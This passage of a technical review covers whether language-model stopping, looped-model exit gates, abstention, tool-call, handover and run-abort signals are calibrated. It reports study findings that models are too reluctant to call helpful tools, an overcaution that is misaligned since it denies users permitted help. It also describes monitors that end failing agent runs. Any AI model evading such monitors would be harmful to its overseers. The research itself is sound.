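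Training can also build the information in these signals into the closing token. Brown and colleagues' method, Settle, starts with 1,000 traces from 50 problems and forces up to 40 answers along each trace. Training then raises the closing token's probability at points after which the answer never changes and lowers it at earlier points. A penalty keeps the model close to its original predictions everywhere else. Without that penalty, the model almost never produced a usable answer.

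On 500 competition problems, Settle reduced Qwen3-4B's average output by 39.9%, from 4,829 tokens to 2,904. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 94.7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Limiting the original model to 4,096 tokens gave 87.7% accuracy and used more tokens on average than Settle. Training the model to imitate the same traces, cut at the first settled answer, gave 87.5% accuracy at about 2,350 tokens, compared with 93.6% for a more aggressive version of Settle at about the same length.

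The trained closing token ranks stopping points well, but the training deliberately pushes its probability below the frequency with which stopping is right. The loss gives a weight of 0.1 to points where the model should stop and 1 to points where it should continue. As with the weighted EOS loss for X-ray reports, the weighting multiplies the odds of stopping, here by 0.1. The target probability is therefore 0.47 where stopping is right 90% of the time, and 0.09 where it is right half the time.

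This distortion may be useful because the program samples the closing token repeatedly, and repeated sampling from a probability calibrated to the outcome makes the model stop too soon. Suppose stopping would be right only 10% of the time at each of the first 20 points. A model calibrated to the outcome would give the closing token a probability of 0.10 at each point, and 88% of its runs would stop by the twentieth. With the weighted loss, the probability is 0.011, and only 20% of runs would stop by then. A probability calibrated to the outcome is suitable when the program compares it with a threshold instead of sampling from it.

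The best weight also depends on the task. On 128 harder problems, a Settle model with the same weight scored 80.5%, compared with 85.6% for the original model. Time also doesn't necessarily fall in proportion to the number of tokens. Settle cut the median response time by 42% when the computer handled one request at a time, but cut total time by only 7% when it handled 32 together.

*TERMINATOR* leaves the language model unchanged and adds a predictor made of one extra layer and an output unit. At every token, the predictor predicts whether the model's final answer has already appeared in the reasoning, and it ends the reasoning when most of the last ten predictions are positive. This shortened reasoning by an average of 14% to 55% across four sets of mathematics, science and coding problems. For Qwen3-8B, the average response time on mathematics problems fell from 32.7 to 14.1 seconds, and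 accuracy stayed close to that of full reasoning in most tests.

The predicted event is the first appearance of the model's own final answer, right or wrong, so even perfectly calibrated predictions wouldn't give the probability that the answer is correct. The training loss also gives equal total weight to the tokens before and after the answer appears. If 70% of training tokens come after it, a prediction of 0.5 corresponds to a true frequency of 70%. The savings also depend on how familiar the material is. A version trained only on coding shortened the reasoning on graduate-level science questions by only 4%.

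Nguyen and colleagues compared ten early-stopping methods on the same recorded traces, using five models and eight sets of questions. No method was consistently best, and it was hard to balance accuracy and compute with any of them, especially on coding and factual questions. They also found signs that models sometimes continued their reasoning in the answer after a closing token was inserted to end it. In those cases, a test that counts only the tokens before the closing token will overstate how many were saved.

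## Are learned exit gates calibrated?

The closing token controls how much a model writes before it answers. Looped models run one block of layers several times for each token, and the exit gate controls how many times. Repeating the block lets a network with few parameters do as much computation as a deeper one.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2025) introduced Ouro, a family of looped models that anyone can download. The smaller version has 1.4 billion parameters in 24 layers and applies those layers up to four times, for a total depth of up to 96. It scored about as well as an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model on most standard tests.

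Ouro can predict the next token after any pass. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, the smaller model's accuracy was 41.2% after one pass, 60.4% after two, 66.7% after three and 67.5% after four. When Zhu and colleagues ran it for eight passes, twice as many as in training, accuracy fell to 64.5%. A good gate would stop the model once further passes no longer help.

A learned exit gate has to be tested for calibration to the outcome rather than to the text, because no text records how many passes its words needed. The natural outcome to use is that no further pass would improve the prediction.

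### From adaptive computation time to Ouro

Graves (2016) introduced adaptive computation time (ACT) for networks that process a sequence step by step. After each round of computation, a small unit outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the network moves on to the next step when the running total reaches about 1. *AdaLoop* (Lee and Qi, 2026) uses nearly the same rule in a module that refines a sound recording before a language model answers questions about it. If the unit outputs 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, the running totals are 0.1, 0.6 and 1.4, so the module stops after three passes. It then averages the three results with weights 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, where the last weight is set so that they sum to 1.

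The numbers in this scheme are usually called halting probabilities, but they act as mixing weights. Training also adds a fixed penalty for each pass, so the numbers depend on the size of that penalty as well as on whether another pass would help. They can still be useful. With one 7-billion-parameter model, AdaLoop used an average of 5.7 passes on questions about properties such as pitch and loudness, and 2.6 on questions about meaning. Its average accuracy was 63.1%, compared with 61.4% when the same module always used four passes.

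PonderNet (Banino et al., 2021) outputs stopping probabilities instead of mixing weights. Its training objective pulls them towards a geometric distribution, in which the stopping probability is the same after every pass.

Ouro's gate belongs to the same family. It computes a weighted sum of the hidden state after pass t and squeezes it into a stopping probability between 0 and 1. The probability of exiting after pass t, written p_t, follows from these values just as the distribution of text lengths follows from the stopping probabilities at each token, except that the last pass takes whatever probability remains. Gate values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, for example, give an exit probability of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 after pass two. The full set is:

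| Pass | Gate value | Exit probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| 4 | none | 0.09 | 1.00 |

Ouro exits at the first pass where the running total of these probabilities reaches a threshold set by the user, rather than sampling from them. With a threshold of 0.5, it always exits after two passes in this example, whereas sampling would exit there 45% of the time. A threshold of 0.6 gives three passes, and 0.95 gives four. The threshold therefore applies to the running total rather than to the gate's value at the current pass, which is the number that would need to be calibrated.

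### What the training objective rewards

Zhu and colleagues first trained the gate together with the rest of the network. For each token, the objective was

Σ p_t ℓ_t − β · H(p), where H(p) = −Σ p_t log p_t

and ℓ_t is the loss from predicting the next token after pass t. Without the entropy term H(p), which rewards spread-out exits, the gate tends to put all its probability on the last pass. The extra weight trains that pass more, which improves its predictions and attracts still more weight. The entropy term's own weight, β, was 0.1 early in training and 0.05 later.

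If the losses were fixed and known, this objective would be lowest when p_t is proportional to exp(−ℓ_t/β). For a token so easy that all four passes predict it equally well, the best exit probabilities are 1/4 each, which correspond to gate values of 0.25, 0.33 and 0.50 after the first three passes. The gate's value after the first pass is therefore only 0.25, even though further passes are certain not to improve the prediction.

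The best gate value also changes with β, even when the benefit of continuing stays the same. If the loss after the first pass is 0.1 nats higher than after each of the others, the best gate value after that pass is 0.11 when β is 0.1 and 0.04 when β is 0.05.

Zhu and colleagues then froze the network and trained only the gate, with a target based on how much each pass helped. If I is the fall in loss from pass t − 1 to pass t, or zero if the loss rose, the target for the gate's value after pass t is

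1 − σ(50 · (I − 0.005))

where σ is the S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The target is close to 0 after a pass that helped a lot. After a pass that brought no gain at all, however, it is only 0.56, and it can't go higher. If half of a group of similar tokens gained 0.1 nats and the other half gained nothing, a gate that had learned its target perfectly would output about 0.29, although the pass was useless half the time.

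The target also describes the pass that has just finished rather than the ones still to come. Small gains are often followed by more small gains, so the gate may work well as a stopping rule, but its value isn't the probability that further passes are useless.

Mishra, Padres and colleagues (2026) argue in *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* that the entropy term also pushes the gate towards similar exit probabilities for easy and hard tokens, because it applies to every token separately. In the four released Ouro models, most tokens exited after two or three passes, depending on the threshold, and almost none after one. Most also exited at the same pass as the token before them.

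Their remedy is to apply the penalty to the average exit distribution over a batch, so that individual tokens can differ. When they trained models of 160 million parameters this way, exits became much more varied. In the few samples they inspected, the tokens that exited early were easy ones, such as commas and spaces.

This change may allocate computation better, but it gives even less reason to expect calibrated values. With the batch average held fixed, each token's contribution to the objective is a weighted sum of its exit probabilities. This sum is lowest when one pass has all the probability. Training therefore pushes the gate toward values near 0 or 1, even when the hidden state leaves it unclear which pass is best.

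### Training on an explicit event

*RecurTrace* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) freezes the original weights of pre-trained Qwen3 models and adds components that let three middle layers run repeatedly. After each pass, a small stopping unit predicts whether any deeper pass would lower the loss on the answer by more than a set margin. Its yes-or-no training labels come from decoding the same example at several depths.

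Cross-entropy on such labels is a proper loss, so there is much more reason to expect calibration from this unit than from Ouro's gate, though only for that event and on data like the training data. The unit is a logistic regression, so it may also be too simple to be fully calibrated.

The published comparison measures accuracy and computation. On 2,400 mathematics questions, a 1.7-billion-parameter RecurTrace model reached 56.9% accuracy with an average of 2.04 passes. The best fixed number of passes was two, which gave 54.7%. Units trained with the ACT and PonderNet objectives on the same network always stopped after one pass, which gave 50.0%.

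RecurTrace had to make at least two passes on every question, so an average of 2.04 means that at most about 100 questions got more than two. The net gain was 53 correct answers, which suggests that the unit was very good at picking questions that would benefit.

Without that minimum, the unit mostly stopped after one pass, even though a second pass raised overall accuracy by nearly five points. Its values may still have been calibrated. If a second pass helps on 30% of questions, a calibrated unit will give many questions a value near 0.3, and a threshold above that will stop all of those questions after one pass.

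Galashov, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Your Breath*, let a model ask for more computation through its vocabulary. The model can give probability to a "don't know" token, which postpones its prediction while it processes a pause token. With one possible pause and no charge for delay, the loss is

−log[(1 − d) · q_1 + d · q_2]

where d is the probability of "don't know", and q_1 and q_2 are the probabilities given to the correct next token before and after the pause.

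The best value of d depends on how much pausing helps as well as how often. For example, among tokens that look alike to the model before the pause, pausing might raise the probability of the correct token from 0.2 to 0.8 in 30% of cases and lower it from 0.8 to 0.5 in the other 70%. The loss is then lowest at d = 0.57, though pausing helps only 30% of the time. If pausing helped in just 1% of cases and made no difference in the rest, the best value would be 1.

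The method improved predictions. After further training on web text, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model had a perplexity of 10.67 without pauses, 10.36 with three pauses and the ordinary loss, and 10.13 with three pauses and the new loss. A "don't know" token can therefore help allocate computation even if it doesn't give the probability that the model doesn't know.

### Gates against simple confidence rules

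A model can also exit early without a learned gate, by checking how confident its current prediction is. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (2022) applied this idea to ordinary transformers, skipping the remaining layers once confidence in a token's prediction passed a threshold. It chose thresholds with a method called Learn then Test, and the measured loss of quality stayed within the set tolerance. Its calibration plots compare that tolerance with the measured loss, so they test the chosen thresholds, not whether predictions with a confidence of 0.9 are right 90% of the time.

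In *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) compared confidence rules with learned gates. They trained small looped models, using up to six passes, on arithmetic expressions modulo 23 with up to ten operations. In some models, a learned gate determined when to exit and set the weight of each pass's loss during training, as in Ouro's joint training. In the others, they fixed the loss weights in advance and added a stopping rule after training. The rule here uses the logit margin, the gap between the two highest logits.

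These are the average numbers of passes each model needed to reach a given accuracy:

| Weight on each pass | Stopping rule | Passes for 95% | Passes for 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, equal | Logit margin | 2.19 | 2.66 |
| Learned, pulled towards equal | Linear gate | 4.49 | 4.49 |
| Learned, pulled towards equal | Two-layer gate | 4.30 | Not reached |
| Fixed, mostly early | Logit margin | 1.38 | 1.50 |
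| Learned, pulled towards early | Linear gate | 2.80 | Not reached |
| Learned, pulled towards early | Two-layer gate | 3.58 | Not reached |

The gates did respond to difficulty, with harder expressions exiting later. To find out what went wrong, Popescu and colleagues froze the trained networks and fitted new gates to them. The new gates worked well on a network trained with fixed weights, but on a network trained jointly with a gate, they did no better than the original gate. Joint training had apparently made the intermediate predictions worse, which no stopping rule could fix. A weak result for a learned gate is therefore not necessarily evidence that its values are inaccurate.

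The results were much closer on the released Ouro models. Popescu and colleagues tested both sizes on six sets of multiple-choice questions and compared the gate with the best of several simple rules, such as those based on confidence or on how little the hidden state had changed since the last pass. Of the 12 comparisons, the simple rule was more accurate in five and used fewer passes in seven, including three where it did both. The gate was more accurate with fewer passes in two. Most of the differences in accuracy were under one point.

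Zhu and colleagues' own results were more favourable to the gate. On MMLU, the gate with the extra gate-only training was the most accurate at every computing budget. At an average of 2.5 passes, it reached 66%, compared with about 64% for the gate with joint training alone. Choosing between two and three passes by coin toss would give 63.6%, so at this budget nearly all the improvement over the coin toss came from the extra training. A rule that stopped when the hidden state changed little came within one or two points of the best gate at moderate budgets.

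Mishra and colleagues also found a benefit when the model generates text. Ouro's released code runs all four passes for every token and then uses the prediction from the chosen pass, so it saves no computation. It runs them all because each pass over a token uses the stored results of the same pass over earlier tokens, and a token that exited early would have no results for the passes it skipped. Mishra and colleagues instead use the results from the last pass that token completed.

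With this change, the reasoning version of the 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro averaged 58.5% on six sets of mathematics, science and coding problems, using a mean of 2.3 passes per token. It averaged 48.9% with two passes for every token and 61.8% with three. These comparisons don't show how much of the gain over two passes came from the gate's choice of tokens, because sending randomly chosen tokens through extra passes might also have helped.

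### The rule that sets the threshold

How researchers choose thresholds can affect whether a gate or a simple rule looks better. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (Pagadala, 2026) tested this on the smaller Ouro model with 8,517 multiple-choice questions that were held out until every threshold was fixed. The study read the gate once per question, at the end of the prompt, and compared it with a probe trained to predict whether the model's current answer would stay the same through all later passes.

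Pagadala used two rules to choose thresholds on separate development questions. The looser rule picked the threshold that saved the most passes while losing at most one percentage point of accuracy compared with running all four passes. The stricter rule also required the upper end of a confidence interval for that loss to be at most one point.

The stricter rule penalises thresholds that change many answers, even if the gains and losses cancel. For example, two thresholds might each lose 0.4 points on 1,000 questions. If one turns four right answers wrong and changes nothing else, the upper limit on its loss is about 0.7 points. If the other turns 24 right answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right, its upper limit is about 1.5 points, and the rule rejects it.

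These are the shares of the four-pass budget saved on the three main sets of test questions:

| Rule for choosing thresholds | Gate | Probe | Probe minus gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 0.359 | 0.337 | −0.022 |
| Stricter | 0.186 | 0.239 | +0.053 |

Changing the rule reversed which method was preferred, although neither the gate nor the probe had changed. Under the looser rule, five of the six operating points lost more than one point of accuracy on the test questions, so that result shows only which method the rule would select, not which one saves more while keeping to the limit. A much simpler method, based on how far the distribution over answers had moved since the previous pass, saved 0.238 under the stricter rule, almost exactly as much as the probe.

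The selected thresholds also show that the gate's numbers mean little as probabilities in this setting. On one set of questions, the looser rule gave a threshold of 0.000019 for the running total. If that total were the probability that the model should have stopped by then, such a low threshold would allow stopping when the model should almost certainly continue. However, Pagadala used the gate once per question, while Zhu and colleagues trained it to act on every token.

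The probe stopped after two passes on 1,785 of the 1,930 questions in Social IQa, a dataset about social situations that was not used to develop the probe. Accuracy fell by 3.26 points, from 43.3% to 40.1%. The gate kept the drop within the one-point limit but saved only 2.8% of the computation.

The probe's output is meant to be a probability, so its calibration can be checked roughly. The probe stopped early only when its estimated probability of a stable answer was at least 0.961. If these estimates were calibrated, no more than about 75 of the early answers would be expected to change on later passes. But stopping early resulted in 63 fewer correct answers overall, so with so few changes, nearly all would have had to be from wrong to right. More likely, the probe was overconfident on these questions.

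### Stopping after the answer is fixed

*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska et al., 2026) recorded when each generated token became fixed, meaning the most probable token no longer changed on later passes. In six of the eight looped models studied, including all four Ouro models, 76–89% of tokens were fixed after one pass. Ouro's gate signalled a stop an average of 3.2 to 4.1 passes later.

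This suggests that the gate stops far too late. However, Olszowiec and colleagues ran Ouro for six passes, although it was trained with four, so some of the delay comes from passes the gate was never trained to judge. The timing also depends on the threshold. Mishra and colleagues saw most exits after two or three passes with thresholds between 0.3 and 0.5.

In the Ouro models and two others, 73–88% of the total change in the output distribution came in passes after the most probable token had stopped changing. This later change makes no difference under greedy decoding, which Olszowiec and colleagues used, but it affects sampled text and the loss used to train Ouro's gate. A gate could therefore correctly predict that another pass will improve the probabilities even when the top token will stay the same.

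Early stopping can also look successful because the extra passes do nothing. Sharma and Vu (2026), in *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, trained small looped models whose predictions depended only on the direction of the hidden state. The hidden state grew so large that later passes barely changed its direction. A confidence rule stopped these models after one pass on every text, saving three-quarters of the passes with almost no loss in performance. But at the smaller size, their perplexity was 6.04, compared with 5.38 for similar models whose hidden states stayed small and whose predictions improved with more passes. A gate that always gave a stopping probability of 1 would be almost perfectly calibrated on the weaker models.

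### What a calibration test would need

We found no reliability diagrams of exit-gate values. The studies of Ouro measure how much accuracy remains after a given saving in computation, but they don't test whether the gate's values match any frequency. Olszowiec and colleagues report calibration errors only for Ouro's next-token predictions. For the smaller base model, the error was 0.057 at its best pass and 0.087 after six passes.

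The closest published figure for the gate measures discrimination. On Pagadala's development questions, the running total had an AUROC of 0.603 for predicting whether the current answer would stay the same, compared with 0.689 for the probe. The gate's ranking was therefore only slightly better than chance, at least when read once per question.

The missing test would take fairly little compute, because a single four-pass run of Ouro gives the prediction after every pass, whereas finding out what a reasoning model would have answered at an earlier point takes extra generation. A tester could record the gate's value after each pass, note whether any later pass lowered the loss by more than a small margin, and plot how often this happened in each bin of gate values.

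The tester would still have to decide what counts as an improvement. A later pass can lower the loss without changing the most probable token, or change that token without making the answer correct, so a gate calibrated for one of these events may be badly calibrated for the others.

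## Are the signals to abstain, call a tool, hand over or give up calibrated?

A model can also decline a question, ask for a tool, pass a task to a stronger model or a person, or abandon a run that is going badly. A calibration test has to check each signal against something different: whether the question is unanswerable, whether the tool would help, whether the model's own answer is wrong, or whether the run will fail.

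### Reading the decision from the output

No single token means "I won't answer", because refusals open in many ways. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected the tokens that begin phrases such as "Insufficient evidence". They then calculated a margin, the highest logit among all other tokens minus the highest among these. Under greedy decoding, the model starts to answer when the margin is positive, and the margin's sign matched the full response 97.6% of the time. One unanswerable question had a margin of 3.25, so the likeliest answering token was about 26 times as probable as the likeliest refusing one.

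A calibration test needs the probability of abstaining, which is the total probability of all the refusing tokens, not the margin. Suppose a model gives 0.4 to "Paris" and 0.2 to each of three words that open a refusal. The margin favours answering, but at temperature 1 the model would refuse 60% of the time.

For tool calls, programs often restrict the model to a list of tool names plus "None" by setting the probability of everything else to zero and rescaling the rest. The resulting probabilities depend on the list as well as on the model. If a model gives 0.06 to "None", 0.04 to the tool names combined and 0.90 to words that would begin an explanation, rescaling raises the probability of "None" to 0.60.

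Developers have also trained models to use special tokens for these decisions. In *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens* (2024), Chuang and colleagues taught models to follow each answer with one token if it was right and another if it was wrong. The relative probability of the two tokens determined whether a larger model took over. Cross-entropy on these labels is a proper loss, which gives reason to expect calibration on similar questions if the training data keeps the natural share of wrong answers. In *I Don't Know* (2024), Cohen and colleagues moved part of the training target to a new "I don't know" token whenever the model's top prediction was wrong. The amount depended on how far the correct token's probability fell below the top prediction's, so the new token's probability doesn't correspond to the frequency of any event.

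Later work applied trained tokens to other decisions, such as postponing a prediction or ending an agent's run. Developers also began building models that output only probabilities.

### Why models answer when they should abstain

Nguyen and colleagues tested ten post-trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of questions, some of them unanswerable. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% for a Qwen model to 41% for a Gemma model.

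To find out why, the researchers fitted an adjustable gate to every attention head and feed-forward layer, the components whose outputs add up to the final logits. A median of 5.2% of components influenced the decision. Those that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that favoured abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the result. A small predictor that used these components' activations was right 12.2 percentage points more often than a decision based on the margin, and abstained needlessly 2.5 times less often. The margin therefore loses some of the information in the components. These results cover decisions and ranking, not whether a stated chance of abstaining matches an observed frequency.

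A model can also tell when it should act and still act too rarely or too often. Dong, Hu and colleagues (*Sensitivity or Criterion?*, 2026) found that two models had nearly the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, on a test of tool decisions. One rarely called the tool even when it should have, and the other called it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have.

They separated the two problems with 1,880 questions about physical situations, such as whether to use a humidifier in a very dry room. A rule scores how much closer the action brings the room to normal, from −3 to 3, and they fit the model's rate of "yes" answers to

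P(yes) = σ(a(u − τ))

where u is the score, σ is the S-shaped function, a measures how well the model distinguishes good actions from bad ones, and τ measures its reluctance to act. Of the 21 models for which they could estimate τ well, 18 were too reluctant. The median model said "yes" to helpful actions only about half the time. No model reliably said "yes" more often at a score of 3 than at 1, so the answers reflected whether an action helped but not how much.

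Part of the models' reluctance to use the tool came from a preference for answering "no". When the question was changed to "Is using the tool a mistake?", "no" meant using it. Comparing the two wordings showed that this preference explained most of the reluctance in 4 of the 16 models tested, while the other 12 remained reluctant.

### More abstention is not better abstention

Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, measured how restricting the output changes tool decisions in three Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Each of 200 requests appeared twice, once with a suitable tool among ten candidates and once with ten unsuitable ones. These are the results for the smallest model when it had to answer in one line:

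| Language | Output | Correctly chose no tool | Chose the right tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Unrestricted | 59.0% | 16.5% |
| English | Tool names or "None" only | 35.5% | 43.0% |
| Korean | Unrestricted | 44.0% | 6.0% |
| Korean | Tool names or "None" only | 63.5% | 38.5% |

In English, the restriction sharply lowers abstention accuracy but raises the share of correct tool choices, so overall accuracy hardly changes (37.8% before and 39.3% after). Lee reports the two scores side by side because a model that always wrote "None" would score 100% on abstention and 0% on tool choice.

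The gains in abstention don't show better judgement either. Across the study, the restriction turned 698 wrong responses into correct abstentions, and 545 of those had originally contained no readable answer. Lee also recorded how much probability the model had placed outside the permitted list. This amount strongly predicted how much harm the restriction did on a given request when it was above about 0.48, but not when it was below.

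Asking a model to judge the value of a tool can make its decisions worse. In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that answers questions about images with tools such as text recognition and object detection. They made the agent answer before and after each of 15,782 tool calls. The call changed a wrong answer to a right one in 11.8% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 9.9%. In the rest, it didn't change whether the answer was right.

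They then tried three ways of making the agent more selective:

| Method | Tool calls per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 2.73 | 70.8% |
| Ask the agent whether a tool is worthwhile | 5.88 | 60.0% |
| Tell the agent to use tools sparingly | 2.40 | 69.8% |
| Separate trained predictor | 1.02 | 72.5% |

The predictor reads the agent's text so far and the proposed call, and allows the call if its output is at least 0.5. As with *TERMINATOR*, training gave the two classes equal total weight, so the output isn't the probability that the call will help. The test of self-reports covered one model and one prompt, so another prompt might do less damage.

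### Models that return only probabilities

*Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) reviews a new class of model that takes a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option without generating text. Software can then accept the top option or escalate the case, depending on that option's probability. TypeSafe AI released the first commercial one, Jev, in September 2026. The company describes it as "neither small nor an LLM" and hasn't published its architecture, so results for Jev are only indirect evidence about language models.

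TypeSafe states that outcomes with a probability of 1.0 "should occur 100% of the time". Brom and Weigang tested this on requests to a virtual assistant, each with five possible intents. When Jev gave its top option a probability of 1.00, that option was right in 724 of 728 Portuguese decisions and 776 of 780 English ones. These errors contradict TypeSafe's statement if it is read literally. However, Jev rounds to two decimals, so 1.00 can mean a probability as low as 0.995, at which a calibrated signal would average 3.6 errors in 728 decisions. Over all decisions, ECE was about 0.02 in both languages.

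Good average calibration didn't make thresholds reliable in other languages. Brom and Weigang chose thresholds on English requests so that at least 95% of accepted decisions should be right. Jev met that target reliably in only 8 of 51 other languages and regional variants, although its ECE never exceeded 0.030. This can happen because Jev was right about 96% of the time in English, so a threshold for a 95% target could accept nearly everything. In a language where Jev is right 92% of the time, its probabilities may fall to match, but a threshold that low still accepts most decisions, so fewer than 95% of them may be right.

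Ordinary typing errors had a similar effect. They lowered Jev's accuracy by only about one or two points, but thresholds chosen on clean text often missed the 95% target. Brom and Weigang also searched for the most damaging typo to make in each of 200 Portuguese requests to a fine-tuned version of Laya, an open model of the same kind. A single typo changed 27.5% of its decisions. Across all the decisions the search overturned, the median probability before the change was 0.9999. A calibrated signal could behave this way, because calibration applies to ordinary requests and the search picked the worst change to each one.

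Whether Jev is overconfident or underconfident depends on the questions. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports overconfidence on 20 of 22 datasets, with a median ECE of 0.028. *TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) reports mostly underconfidence on artificial support tickets and emails whose correct labels follow from stated rules. Wrong labels in the public datasets may explain part of the difference, because they cause some right answers to be scored as errors.

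The underconfidence led to many false alarms in one test. If missing a phishing email is as bad as 20 false alarms, the best rule is to flag every email with a phishing probability above 1/21, or 4.8%. Jev gave nearly all legitimate emails a higher probability than that, so the rule flagged 498 of 500 emails.

Jev also abstained too rarely. When Sharma and colleagues removed the right option and offered "none of the above", Jev chose it only about half the time, while Kev, a family of open models built on Qwen, almost always chose it. When the researchers deleted the detail that decided between two priority levels, Jev still gave its top level an average probability of 0.89.

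### What wording and the number of options change

If a customer's message is twice as likely to concern a lost card as a late payment, adding "weather" to the list of options shouldn't change that ratio. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) tested this in nearly 300,000 calls to Jev. It tracked the odds between the right answer and the most likely wrong one when each had a probability of at least 5%.

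Adding one off-topic option typically changed those odds by a factor of about 1.2 beyond random variation, even though the new option received almost no probability. With 255 options, the typical factor was about 2.8, enough to turn an even split into 73% and 27%. A calibration test could easily miss the effect of a single added option, because that option barely changed Jev's accuracy or ECE.

Adding a paraphrase of the wrong answer split that answer's probability between the two wordings. The right answer's probability changed little, from 0.66 to 0.64. If a list contains two wordings of the right answer, a similar split could push both below a threshold and send the case to a human unnecessarily.

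Rajput and colleagues found that asking a separate yes/no question about each option made the numbers stable, but picking the option with the highest "yes" probability was right 8.7 percentage points less often than using the ordinary list.

The format of a question also affects accuracy. *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (Porcedda, 2026) tested Jev on 365 descriptions of events whose exact probabilities follow from the text, for example from counts or Bayes' rule. Jev's average error was 0.08 when it was asked for a yes/no probability, 0.11 when it answered on a ten-level scale from false to true, and 0.24 when it chose between "True" and "False".

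Porcedda suggests that the two-option format hides a third share, U, for "uncertain", and rescales the rest:

P(True) = T / (1 − U)

If T is 0.400 and U is 0.367, Jev would report 0.632. A curve based on this idea fitted the distortion well, but U was estimated from the fit and nobody has observed it in the model. Another process could produce the same curve.

Rewording can change the decisions as well as the probabilities. When Sharma and colleagues worded one rule for ticket priority in several ways, Jev's accuracy varied by 24 percentage points. Tang and Zheng cite a test in which yes/no option names flipped 76.9% of one open model's decisions and 19.5% of another's. Someone who calibrates a threshold with one wording therefore needs to test it again after changing the question or the list.

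### Handing over to a larger model

A small model on a local device can pass difficult steps to a larger one. In *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat*, Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) hand over a step when the perplexity of the small model's chosen action exceeds a threshold. For programming problems, they tried thresholds equivalent to a geometric mean token probability between 0.87 and 0.92, which is not the probability that the program works.

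They argue that long reasoning can prevent a useful handover, because the model becomes more certain of an action even when it is a poor one. This is consistent with certainty in forced answers continuing to rise after accuracy levels off. Their system therefore stops the reasoning once a probe indicates that the model has settled on an action, then checks the perplexity.

The two thresholds affect each other, so Farzaneh and Simeone choose them together with Learn then Test. They run the complete system on sample tasks with each pair of thresholds and keep only the pairs for which statistical tests support both a minimum average reward and a maximum share of handovers. With 90% probability over the choice of sample, both limits hold for new tasks of the same kind. On three of the four task types, the system used 43–65% less reasoning than methods that only hand over.

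This approach doesn't require perplexity to be calibrated, because the tests measure each threshold's results directly. If no pair passes, the system never hands over, which keeps it within the limit on handovers but doesn't guarantee anything about the reward.

### Giving up on a failing run

The monitor in *StopLoss* predicts whether a coding agent's run will fail. The researchers fine-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 61,315 excerpts from finished runs. Excerpts from failed runs were labeled "ABORT", even those from early in the run. Excerpts from successful runs were labeled "CONTINUE", or "DELIVER" in the last two steps. The monitor reads the agent's three most recent steps, and its score is the probability of "ABORT" relative to the other two labels.

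The training gives some reason to expect the score to match the share of similar excerpts that come from failed runs, but the study doesn't test this. Even a perfectly calibrated score wouldn't give the share of good runs that the monitor ends by mistake, because one high score is enough to end a run.

The study's calibration data for one agent contained 90 successful runs with 348 checks between them. If 5% of the checks (17) exceeded the threshold, and each was in a different run, the monitor would end 19% of the successful runs. The researchers instead set the threshold so that the highest score exceeded it in at most 5% of the successful runs, which meant the monitor would wrongly end no more than four of them.

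This limit didn't carry over to every new set of tasks. With the same agent and threshold, the monitor ended 1.0% of successful runs on one set of programming tasks and 27.8% on another. It ranked failures almost equally well on both, with AUROCs of 0.622 and 0.614 among checks at similar cost. The median successful run took 16 steps on the second set instead of 13, which allows a fourth check. If checks were independent, one more would raise the rate only from 1.0% to about 1.3%, so most of the increase probably came from higher scores.

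The monitor still reduced the cost per solved task by 24.2% on the second set. In general, this cost falls when

g > m + r

where g is the share of running costs that early stopping avoids, m is the cost of monitoring as a share of the original running costs, and r is the share of successful runs that the monitor ends. On the second set, the monitor avoided about 45% of the running costs after paying for itself, but lost 28% of the solutions. That is a good trade only for an operator who can replace a lost solution by running another task.

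Better ranking doesn't always lower costs either. When Claude Opus 5 monitored another agent on the first set of tasks, its AUROC was 0.747, above the small monitor's 0.561. But its checks cost 45% as much as the runs, and the cost per solved task rose by 35%.

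## Does calibration improve with pre-training scale?

Nearly all the evidence on scale concerns a model's confidence in an answer or in the next token, not its decisions to stop, abstain or hand over. The findings seem to conflict, mostly because the studies measured different signals. Calibration improves steadily with size in one well-known study, shows no trend in another, and in a third improves so slowly that no model anyone could build would be large enough to be well calibrated.

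### Multiple choice and self-evaluation

Kadavath and colleagues reported the best-known improvement in calibration with scale in 2022. They compared base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. The signal was the probability the model gave to its preferred option, which they compared with how often that option was correct. Larger models had lower calibration error on BIG Bench, a large collection of tasks from many contributors, and in almost all the other tests.

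These results depended on the format. The model saw every option before choosing, and it answered with the option's letter, which is a single token. Worked examples in the prompt improved calibration, but replacing one option with "none of the above" made it much worse. Even the largest model chose that option too rarely, and 20 worked examples didn't help. Choosing "none of the above" is the closest equivalent to abstaining in these questions, so the study's best results don't extend to that decision.

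Larger models were also better on most tasks at estimating the probability that their own answers were true, though without worked examples these probabilities were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 0.5. On programming problems, the Brier score did not improve with size. The small models' programs were almost always wrong, so a small model could score well by answering "False" nearly every time.

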